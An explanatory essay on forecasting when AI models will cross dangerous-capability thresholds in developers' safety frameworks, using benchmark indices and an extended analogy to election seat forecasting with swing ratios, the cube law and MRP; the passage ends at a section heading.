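# Forecasting Dangerous Capability Thresholds from Benchmark Trends

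## Capability thresholds and the benchmark averages used to anticipate them

Forecasting a dangerous capability threshold means estimating whether, or when, an AI model will become able to do a specific harmful thing, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Several leading AI companies have published policies that name such abilities in advance and the precautions each one calls for. Forecasters usually start from benchmark scores, because nearly every model has them and averages over many tests rise smoothly enough to extrapolate with a straight line. But a threshold is either crossed or not, and a good estimate of the average can still give the wrong answer about whether a model will cross it.

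### Benchmarks and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A single benchmark eventually stops being useful as models improve, because it can only distinguish between models in a middle range of ability. Weak models all score close to the level of guessing, and strong ones all score close to 100%.

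An aggregate index is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The simplest is a plain average, but models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, so more rigorous indices use a statistical model to place every benchmark and AI model on a common scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal version, the AECI, which uses a different set of benchmarks, so values on the two indices are not directly comparable.

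No index measures a dangerous ability directly. Some abilities, such as helping novices build weapons, are too dangerous to test directly, so developers use measurable stand-ins called proxy tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes running these tests before deployment, with performance levels fixed in advance. A poor result can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI says a good result does not establish that it has, and the company then turns to expert testers and outside evaluations. Forecasting from an index therefore requires two inferences, from the index to the proxy test and from the proxy test to the real ability.

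### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the responses to them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards or must take some other action. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists elements the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, an intention to test models at their full ability, and a schedule for the testing. Lawmakers have also borrowed from the frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

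Developers revise these thresholds often, so the version matters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but in September OpenAI was still judging a new model against the Critical level for cyber. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the wording summarised below comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

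| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significant help for people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making and using catastrophic weapons; a further level for novel weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can make one without human intervention | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
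| Cyber | No separate threshold | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Models could "fully substitute" for its research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: "fully automated AI R&D" | AI progress speeds up substantially over past rates, or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

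Every entry describes a change in what people can do or in how fast research goes, not a test score. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. No benchmark measures that difference. Anthropic's level for novel weapons concerns whether a team with, say, millions of dollars could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. Forecasting any of these changes from an index requires assuming a threshold location, τ, the index value at which a model would cross the threshold. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

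Companies also differ in what they must do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Its 2025 text says to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified a Critical safeguards standard. GovAI recounts that Anthropic made a similar commitment in early versions of its policy, to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has kept its own plans separate from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Some fixed consequences remain. For instance, if a model crosses the AI-research threshold and Anthropic heavily redacts its public risk report, the company must bring in an outside reviewer.

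### Why a test on the day comes late

A company could in principle skip the forecasting, test each new model when it is ready, and act on the result. The best recent example of acting on test results is OpenAI's response to Astra, a model still in development, in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite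 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported a pause in certain other frontier training, and Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

After more testing, OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold. It released the model two days later, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). For 25 days, the best available assessment had therefore been that the model had possibly crossed the threshold.

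This seems partly a success for testing and pausing, since it set OpenAI back by about four weeks. OpenAI sensibly treats a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule out a crossing. But it started from a good position because it had already classed earlier models as High in cyber, a level that carries its own safeguards. The pause also shows that some work on Astra had taken place under weaker controls than the company wanted once it saw the results. A warning in the spring would have let OpenAI put the stronger controls in place before that work.

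Safeguards can also take much longer than four weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its protections) at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give the completion date as 6 October, seven and a half months later. The deadline was January 2027, and the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach the goal at all. Its current protections against biological weapons also took months. Anthropic described them as under construction in October 2024 and switched them on in May 2025. Even a smaller job takes weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was holding back a model while it strengthened protections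 against unauthorised hacking, although its policy had no cyber threshold. A further delay was possible in January.

Testing is also slow, and rushing it makes it less thorough. Anthropic's first framework required a full round of tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late, found that the schedule favoured frequent testing over thorough testing, and moved to a six-month interval in 2024. The same framework had called for a safety buffer, meaning that tests should flag a model while it was still a factor of six in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) below the threshold. This buffer was in effect a forecast, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It dropped the figure but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

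Companies sometimes act on a forecast. OpenAI says that in June 2025 it saw its models approaching the High threshold for biology and described the safeguards and extra testing it was preparing.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. For OpenAI, such an estimate is close to a threshold forecast, because the upper two tiers for biology and cyber in its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. Anthropic goes further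 by making expectation part of a threshold, since its doubling test for AI research counts a speed-up that the company will "observe or expect".

### Three questions that people confuse

"When will AI cross the threshold?" can stand for at least three questions, and evidence on one can be poor evidence on another.

Testing can in principle show whether an existing model has crossed a capability threshold, though the answer may stay open for a long time. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI-research threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic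 risk from them was low. The reviewers had access to extensive non-public data and almost four months of hindsight.

A forecaster can also ask whether any model will have crossed the threshold by a fixed date, say the end of 2027. This includes models that nobody has trained yet, and one crossing is enough. Suppose five models will come out by then, each with a 10% chance of crossing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five chances instead depend on one guess about where the threshold lies, so that the models cross together or not at all, the chance stays at 10%.

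A forecaster may instead be asked when a model will cross the threshold. A full answer is a probability distribution over dates, which also gives the probability of a crossing by any fixed date. A single probability for the end of 2027 gives little indication of whether to expect a crossing in 2028 or in 2035. If an index climbs 12 points a year, placing the threshold 3 points too high makes the predicted date three months late, which may be tolerable for planning. But the same error would lead a forecaster to conclude that a model scoring within those 3 points had not crossed the threshold when it had.

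Anthropic gave two of these answers within two days in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the AI-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

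### Some statistical terms

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers scatter around their average. If a model takes the same test four times and scores 47, 49, 49 and 55, the average is 50 and the gaps from it are −3, −1, −1 and 5. The squares of these gaps (9, 1, 1 and 25) average 9, and the square root of 9 gives a standard deviation of 3. An index that averages several tests is steadier than the individual tests if their errors are independent. Averaging *n* such tests with the same standard deviation divides it by √*n*, so nine tests with a standard deviation of 3 each give an index with a standard deviation of 1.

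The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the usual model for an error that is the sum of many small influences. Small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors in either direction are equally likely. About 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to score 150 on an index, with a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold is 153. The model crosses the threshold if its score is more than one standard deviation above the forecast. About 32% of outcomes fall outside one standard deviation, and half of those are on the high side, so the chance of crossing is about 16%.

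An S-shaped curve describes a quantity that starts near zero, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near its ceiling. The usual version is the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)),

where *x* is the index value, *m* is the value at which *p* reaches 50%, and *s* sets how gradual the climb is. When *p* is the expected score on one test, the result is that test's link curve. With *m* = 150 and *s* = 5, a model at 150 on the index should score 50% and a model at 155 should score 73%. The same five-point step from 165 to 170 lifts the score only from 95% to 98%.

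Elections are a useful comparison because forecasters use the national vote share, an average, to predict individual seats, each of which is a yes-or-no result that a small shift in votes can reverse. They have also had decades of results against which to measure how often and how badly those predictions are wrong.

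## Why a small error in an average can reverse a yes-or-no outcome

In elections to the British House of Commons and the US House of Representatives, each district elects one member, whatever the margin of victory. If only two parties stand, a party wins the seat with 50.1% of the district's vote, just as it would with 80%, but gets nothing with 49.9%. A forecaster can therefore estimate the national vote to within a point and still be wrong about many seats. The number of seats they get wrong depends mostly on how many districts are close to 50%.

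### From votes to seats

A seats-votes curve gives the share of seats a party wins for each share of the national vote. Analysts often draw it from a single election. They add the same number of percentage points to the party's vote share in every district, count the seats again, and repeat with a different number. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) explains that the result is a staircase because the seat share jumps each time another district passes 50%. With hundreds of districts, the steps are small enough that a smooth curve approximates them well.

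To get a formula for the smooth curve, assume that the party's vote shares across districts follow a bell curve with mean *v* and standard deviation *s*. Here *s* measures how much the districts differ from one another, not how unsure anyone is about them. If *v* is exactly 0.5, half of the districts are above the winning line. If *v* is one standard deviation above 0.5, the line cuts the bell curve one standard deviation below its centre, and 84% of the districts are above it. In general,

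seat share = Φ((v − 0.5)/s),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

The slope of Φ at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the slope of the seats-votes curve at an even vote is about 0.4/*s*. This slope is the swing ratio, the number of percentage points of seats a party gains for each extra percentage point of votes. In *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Multiparty Systems*, Linzer treats a ratio of three or more as typical of a party that is highly vulnerable to defeat but gains seats quickly when its vote rises.

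In a chamber of 650 seats with *s* = 0.137, or 13.7 points, the swing ratio is 0.4/0.137, or about 2.9, and 2.9% of 650 is 19 seats. So the party has between 49% and 50% of the vote in about 19 districts, and it would win all of them if it did one point better everywhere. If the polls put the party at 51% when its real support is 49%, the forecaster expects 344 seats and a majority, but the party wins 306 and goes into opposition. A two-point error in the average has made the forecast wrong about whether the party wins a majority, which is the question most people care about.

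### The cube law and what Tufte found

The spread of 13.7 points comes from a rule about British elections. According to Nuffield College's *Cube rule*, the former MP James Parker Smith told a royal commission in 1910 that if two parties' votes are in the ratio A:B, their seats will be in the ratio A³:B³. The political scientist David Butler rediscovered the rule about 40 years later and found that it fit the 1931, 1935 and 1945 elections surprisingly well. Under this rule, a party with 51% of the vote gets 53% of the seats.

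In 1950 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Alan Stuart showed that the cube law requires district vote shares to follow roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 13.7 points (Curtice 2010, *So What Went Wrong with the Electoral System*). The two match closely even when the vote is far from even. At 60% of the vote, the cube law gives 77.1% of the seats and the normal distribution gives 76.7%. British constituencies had almost exactly that standard deviation in 1935, 1945 and 1950. But *Behind the Cube Rule*, by Maloney, Pearson and Pickering, points out that Kendall and Stuart gave no reason why constituencies should have this spread.

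Tufte, in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two-Party Systems* (1973), tested the law on 132 elections in three countries and three US states. He first fitted a straight line to each set of results. The line's slope estimates the swing ratio, and the line also gives the vote share at which a party would win half the seats.

| Elections | Swing ratio | Vote needed for half the seats |
|---|---|---|
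| Britain, 1945–1970 | 2.83 | 50.2% (Labour) |
| New Zealand, 1946–1969 | 2.27 | 51.4% (Labour) |
| US House, 1868–1970 | 2.39 | 49.1% (Democrats) |
| US House, 1948–1970 | 1.93 | 48.8% (Democrats) |
| New Jersey, 1926–1947 | 2.10 | 61.3% (Democrats) |
| New Jersey, 1947–1969 | 3.65 | 52.0% (Democrats) |
| New York, 1934–1966 | 1.28 | 54.3% (Democrats) |

Tufte tested the cube law directly by comparing a party's odds of winning a seat with its odds of winning a vote. If the law holds, a graph of the logarithm of the seat odds against the logarithm of the vote odds is a straight line with a slope of 3, and it passes through the point where both parties have half the votes and half the seats. The British data passed this test, with a slope of 2.88, but the other six data sets failed. Tufte concluded that the rule was not a law, and recommended assuming, as a rule of thumb, that each additional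 percentage point of the vote brings a party 2.5 percentage points more of the seats.

He also objected on political grounds. The cube law implies that votes turn into seats at the same rate everywhere and that the system always treats both parties alike. In New Jersey before 1947, the Democrats would have needed 61% of the vote to win half the seats, a bias that anyone relying on the cube law would have missed.

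Above all, a forecaster has to estimate the slope from current data. Britain's slope fell after Tufte wrote. Curtice reports that the standard deviation of the vote across constituencies rose from 13.5 points in 1955 to 22.2 in 2010, as Conservative and Labour support became concentrated in different regions. By the formula above, this lowers the swing ratio from 3.0 to 1.8. In a 650-seat chamber, a one-point error in the vote would then put the seat forecast off by 12 seats instead of 19.

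A count of close seats provides a check on the formula. Curtice classes a seat as marginal if the Conservatives would win between 45% and 55% of its two-party vote in an evenly split election. These seats fell from 27.2% of the total in 1955 to 15.0% in 2010. Since the band is ten points wide, this is 2.7% of seats per point of vote in 1955 and 1.5% in 2010. Both figures are somewhat lower than the bell curve predicts, because fewer seats were near the middle than in a bell curve with the same spread. The gap was wider in 2010, when the distribution was less like a bell curve.

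US House elections support the same explanation. In *Modelling the determinants of swing ratio and bias in US House elections*, Brady and Grofman found a correlation of 0.91 from 1850 to 1980 between the swing ratio and the share of seats with a vote between 45% and 55%. In 1850, 59% of seats were that close and the swing ratio was 5.2. In 1980, the figures were 16% and 1.5. For a more recent map, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* that one more point of the national vote brings a party 7.8 of the 435 seats, a swing ratio of 1.8. Under simulated maps that ignored party advantage, it would bring 9.2 seats. They also found that the Democrats needed 51.1% of the vote to win half the House. A forecaster who assumed that 50% was enough would get the majority wrong in a close year even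 with a perfect estimate of the vote.

### One named district

The swing ratio describes a total. Many questions are about one particular seat, and there the arithmetic is less forgiving.

Let *m* be the party's expected lead over the 50% line in that district, so that an expected vote of 52% means *m* = 2 points. The actual vote will differ from the expected one, because of a popular candidate, say, or a local scandal. Assume that this difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The party wins unless the difference is worse than −*m*, so

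chance of winning = Φ(m/σ).

This has the same form as the seats-votes curve, with σ in place of *s*. Here σ is the forecaster's uncertainty about a single district, which is usually much smaller than the differences between districts.

If σ is 3 points, for illustration, a party forecast to get exactly 50% has an even chance of passing 50%. If that forecast is one point too low and should be 51%, the party's real chance is Φ(1/3), or 63%. A one-point error at the 50% line therefore changes the chance by 13 percentage points, while the same error changed the seat share by only 2.9 points in the 650-seat example.

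Tufte cites work by Donald Stokes that gives an idea of realistic values for σ. Stokes found that district swings had a standard deviation around the national average of about 1.8 points in Britain and 5.4 in the United States. If this variation were a forecaster's only source of uncertainty, a one-point error at the line would change the estimated chance of winning by 21 percentage points in a British seat and by 7 in an American one.

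The effect shrinks quickly with distance from the line. The next table illustrates this, again with σ = 3, for a forecaster who overestimates the vote by one point.

| Expected lead | Forecast chance of winning | Correct chance | Error in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50.0% | 36.9% | 13.1 points |
| 3 points | 84.1% | 74.8% | 9.4 points |
| 6 points | 97.7% | 95.2% | 2.5 points |
| 10 points | 99.96% | 99.87% | 0.1 points |

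The total is much steadier than a marginal seat because its sensitivity is the average over all the districts, and most of them are far from 50%. In the 650-seat example with an even vote, nearly half of the districts are more than 10 points from 50%, where a one-point error makes almost no difference. Tufte found an extreme case in the 1968 US House election. If the Democrats had done one point better in every district, they would have gained only four seats, and if they had done one point worse, they would have lost two. He attributed much of this to legislators drawing safe districts for themselves.

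Adding up many seats also cancels errors specific to one district. Suppose each of the 650 results differs from its forecast by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Some marginal seats go one way and some go the other, so the standard deviation of the total is just under 6 seats. A one-point error shared by every district moves the total by 19 seats. A forecaster who only needs to predict who wins the chamber can therefore largely ignore local errors and focus on the national average, though a candidate in a marginal seat has to consider both.

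### Why confidence makes a forecast fragile

Since the slope at the line is 0.4/σ, a smaller σ makes a forecast more sensitive. Suppose two forecasters both expect a party to lead the 50% line by 2 points in some district. The cautious one uses σ = 3 and gives the party a 75% chance. The confident one uses σ = 1 and gives it 98%. Both relied on the same national polls, which turn out to be 3 points too generous, so the party should have been 1 point below the line. With that correction, the cautious forecaster's chance drops from 75% to 37%, and the confident forecaster's from 98% to 16%. (All of these numbers are illustrations.)

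For a fixed lead *m*, a very small error changes the forecast most when σ equals *m*. If σ is much smaller than *m*, an error of a fraction of a point barely changes the forecast, but the forecast collapses almost at once when the error gets close to the size of the lead. This is arguably worse than being sensitive throughout, because checking the model with small errors will not reveal the problem.

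The confident forecaster was wrong to leave the polls' own error out of σ. The squares of independent standard errors add, so if the national average has a standard error of *e*, the formula should use √(σ² + *e*²) in place of σ. With σ = 1 and *e* = 3, this gives 3.2 points, and the chance falls from 98% to 74%. The right figure to publish before the election was 74%, even though the polls turned out to be wrong.

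### From a district to a capability threshold

Forecasting a capability threshold is like forecasting the result in one particular district. Getting 631 of 650 seats right is a good election forecast, but a developer has only a few thresholds and each matters separately, so correct forecasts for the others don't make up for an error on one. A developer that correctly forecasts mathematics, coding and translation but is wrong about biological weapons has failed to forecast the kind of capability its safety framework is meant to address.

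Write *A* for a model's level on an aggregate index and τ for the threshold location. Then

chance that the model has crossed = Φ((A − τ)/σ),

where σ covers everything that could make this particular capability higher or lower than the index suggests. The slope at the threshold is again 0.4/σ. Only the difference between *A* and τ enters the formula, so an index value that is 2 points too high has exactly the same effect as a threshold placed 2 points too low. Here the comparison with elections flatters the AI forecaster. The law fixes the winning line at 50% in a two-party race, whereas τ is an estimate with an error of its own.

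A small change in a model's published score can change whether it is judged to have crossed a threshold. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. The 11 November 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Suppose a threshold lies at 167.5 and σ is 3, both invented for illustration. The chance that Astra had crossed would be 31% at 166 and 69% at 169, so someone who had to write "crossed" or "not crossed" would probably have changed the answer. The same three points would hardly matter for a threshold at 150 or 190.

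Epoch AI also publishes the probability that one model is more capable than another, which depends on a difference in the same way. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, Astra leads Opus 5.5 by about 0.6 standard deviations and Fable 5.1 by about 2.3. If both leads were half a standard deviation smaller, the chance would fall to 53% for Opus 5.5, almost a coin toss, but only to 97% for Fable 5.1.

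The right σ differs between capabilities. For example, a task that requires every one of many steps to succeed may go from almost impossible to fairly reliable over a short stretch of the index. A forecaster who knew exactly where that stretch was could use a small σ. In practice, σ should also include the uncertainty about where it is.

### Errors in the date

The arithmetic is kinder to a forecaster who only has to say when a crossing will happen. If the index is at *A* today and rises by *r* points a year, it reaches the threshold after

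(τ − A)/r years.

An error in the distance τ − *A* therefore shifts the forecast date by that error divided by *r*. For illustration, if *r* is 16 points a year, a five-point error shifts the date by 0.31 years, or just under four months. If σ = 3, the same error can change the estimated probability that a single model has crossed the threshold from 50% to 95%. The verdict formula does not include *r*, so faster progress makes dates more accurate but does not make verdicts more reliable.

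Actual rates are close to the one in the example. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without a reasoning feature. A five-point error would move a forecast date by ten months at the old rate and by a little over four months at the newer one. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

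Four months can still be a long time, though. If scores rise 16 points a year, a developer that needs seven and a half months to prepare, as Anthropic did for its jailbreak-finding system, has to start when its models are 10 points below the threshold. At half that speed, it has to start at 5 points below. Faster progress makes the forecast date more accurate, but the developer has to make the forecast when its models are further below the threshold.

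The same reasoning works for measures that grow exponentially. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Its logarithm rises in a roughly straight line, so the doubling time takes the place of the speed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months and extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from about one hour, roughly the level in March 2025, this takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months, which gives METR's central estimate of mid-2029. If the task that matters takes twice as long as METR assumed, the date slips by one doubling, or seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months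 by November 2026, so the same misjudgement now delays the date by about half as much.

METR also tested how noise in its data affected the date. It made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of noise, such as the choice of tasks and models, and recalculated the date each time. The overall 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But when METR used only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027, before that interval began. METR attributed most of its uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the difference between its tasks and real work, neither of which the interval covered.

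An error in the speed matters more the further away the threshold is. If the speed is really 12 points a year and not 16, a threshold 4 points away arrives after four months instead of three, a difference that would affect few plans. A threshold 20 points away arrives after 20 months instead of 15. The current speed is also uncertain. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A threshold ten months away at the central estimate would be under seven months away at the top of that interval and over fifteen at the bottom.

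### Models arrive in jumps

The index has risen smoothly so far, but models appear one at a time. Epoch AI's data contain 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 16 to 104 days and averaged 53, and the increases ranged from 0.3 to 6 points and averaged a little over 2. A trend line may pass through a threshold during one of these gaps, but no model crosses the threshold until a developer finishes a better one.

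Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index on 9 November 2026, when the previous high was 169 and Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 168. The trend line would not reach a hypothetical threshold of 170 until the first days of January 2027, or one of 173 until the second half of March. Fable 5.2 passed both on the same day, so an error in estimating the threshold would not have changed the crossing date if the true and estimated values were both between 170 and 173. But if the true threshold was 168.9 and the forecaster put it at 169.1, that small error would have moved the crossing to a different model from a different company.

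A forecast of a crossing date therefore cannot be more precise than the interval between releases. In Epoch AI's data, a randomly chosen day falls on average about a month before the next record. A forecaster would need to know the companies' release plans to do better. It might be more useful to forecast which model generation will probably cross the threshold, without specifying the day.

The problem is worse when forecasting a single developer's progress, which can be very uneven. Anthropic took 70 days to go from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in early 2026, and gained one point on the ECI. That May it released Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7, and 12 days later Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. An analyst who extrapolated from the Opus models would have expected a rise of that size to take many months. Release dates also come later than the dates that matter for safeguards during development,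 by almost four weeks in Astra's case.

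## How election forecasters turn a national vote into seats, and how often they miss

A national poll estimates each party's vote share but is little help in predicting who will win any one district. To forecast seats, an analyst also needs a swing model, a rule for distributing the national change in vote share across districts. These models range from a single subtraction to a statistical analysis with thousands of parameters. The simple ones have been surprisingly hard to improve on for predicting seat totals, and none of them forecasts well when the national polls are badly wrong.

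### Uniform and proportional swing

David Butler helped make uniform swing a standard tool of British election analysis. The method needs only the last result in each district and an estimate of the change in the national vote. The analyst adds each party's national change, in percentage points, to its last share in every district, then counts the seats each party would win. This produces a single seat total for each party but doesn't estimate the margin of error.

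Proportional swing uses the same inputs, but the analyst multiplies instead of adding. If a party's national vote falls by a quarter, the analyst cuts its vote by a quarter in every district, so the party loses the most points where it was strongest.

Suppose two parties contest three districts with equal turnout. One party won 40% of the vote last time, and polls now show it at 30%.

| | District A | District B | District C | Overall | Seats |
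|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last election | 62% | 54% | 4% | 40% | 2 |
| Uniform swing (−10 points) | 52% | 44% | −6% | 30% | 1 |
| Proportional swing (× 0.75) | 46.5% | 40.5% | 3% | 30% | 0 |

Both rules use the same national vote but give different results in district A. Uniform swing also gives the party an impossible −6% in district C. Replacing that with zero raises the party's overall share to 32%, so the analyst has to take another three points from each of A and B to get back to 30%. The party then has 49% in A and loses the seat. Correcting the figure for a district the party was never going to win has therefore changed the forecast for one it might have won.

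This happened on a large scale in 2024, when the British Conservatives were heading for a fall of about 20 points. Hanretty (2024), in *Why wait for Survation?*, calculated on the eve of the election that uniform swing would give them a negative vote in almost 90 seats. Those negative votes added up to nearly 350,000, or roughly 1% of the national total, which the party had to lose in other seats instead. Proportional swing can give a party more than 100% of the vote, though this problem matters less often. If the party in the example rose from 40% to 66%, it would get 102% of the vote in district A.

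Which rule fits better depends on the election. According to *Uniform swing versus proportional swing*, Butler and Dennis Kavanagh concluded that uniform swing had predicted the 1979 result better, as it had at previous elections. The same article tested both rules on the elections from 1997 to 2005, using the actual national votes. Both failed in 1997, but in 2001 and 2005 neither was wrong by more than 16 seats for any of the three main parties. Proportional swing did slightly better in 2001 and uniform swing in 2005.

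### Allowing for local deviations

Real districts do not all move by the same amount. In the early 1990s the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King developed a model that keeps the common shift but adds a random local deviation to each district:

new share = expected share + national swing + local deviation.

The analyst can base the expected share on the last result and other facts, such as whether the sitting member is standing again. The analyst then uses past elections to estimate the usual size of local deviations, and simulates the election many times to get a probability for every seat and a range for the total. In the example above, if local deviations have a standard deviation of 3 points, the party has a 75% chance of holding district A and a 2% chance of holding B. Under plain uniform swing, the forecast would have been a certain win in A and a certain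 loss in B.

In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King use a model of this family to forecast every US House and Senate seat in 2026 from election results going back to 1946, with uncertainty calibrated to past elections. They point out that a forecaster is underconfident if candidates given a 90% chance always win. A model like this goes wrong if the analyst underestimates how much districts deviate, or treats their deviations as independent when many have the same cause.

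Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, in *Combining national and constituency polling for forecasting*, dealt with the negative votes. Their model, which they used for the 2015 British election, starts with a forecast of the national vote and an estimate of each party's current support in each constituency. They took the latter from 187 constituency polls, national survey data, past results and the census. The rule is

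new share = F(F⁻¹(current share) + x),

where F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and F⁻¹ turns a vote share into the corresponding position along that curve. The same shift *x* applies in every constituency. The analyst chooses *x* so that the new shares, weighted by turnout, add up to the national forecast.

The curve, chosen from several that were tried, is the cumulative curve of a generalised normal distribution, which gives generalised normal swing its name. With the chosen settings it is almost straight between about 10% and 90%, so most constituencies get something close to uniform swing. It flattens near the ends, and no share can fall below zero. In the three-district example it gives 49% in A, 41% in B and a small fraction of 1% in C, much the same as correcting uniform swing by hand. But the method adjusts the constituency shares to match the national forecast, so an error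 in that forecast carries over into the seat forecast.

### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP, estimates each constituency's vote from the types of people who live there instead of applying a fixed swing rule. The pollster interviews a national sample, often more than 20,000 people, and estimates how a person's vote depends on age, sex, education, past vote and the kind of constituency they live in. The pollster then uses the census and other records to work out how many people of each type live in each constituency. One type might be men aged 18 to 24 with A-levels who did not vote last time. To estimate a party's vote in a constituency, the pollster multiplies the number of people of each type by their estimated chance of supporting the party and adds up the results.

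In *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024), Chris Hanretty, who worked on the polling company Survation's model, says it has just under ten thousand parameters. Hanretty says much of the model's predictive power comes from facts about places, above all how each constituency voted last time, rather than from voters' personal characteristics.

MRP estimates tend to be too high where a party is weak and too low where it is strong, which is called attenuation. Their swings can therefore look proportional even when the true swing is uniform. Hanretty showed how attenuation can change over a campaign by fitting one small model to successive waves of the British Election Study. In February 2014, each extra point the Liberal Democrats had won in a constituency at the last election predicted only a third of a point more support there. The figure rose around elections, and came close to the full point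 that uniform swing implies just before the 2017 election. The model had stayed the same, but people's answers had come to reflect the contest in their own constituency. This shift is not reliable, because the figure was still quite low in the wave before the 2015 election.

Other errors come from the sample. People who join internet panels or answer a pollster's calls differ from those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't remove that difference. A pollster can correct for age or education, but not for something like interest in politics, which no census measures.

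### Britain in 1997 and 2015

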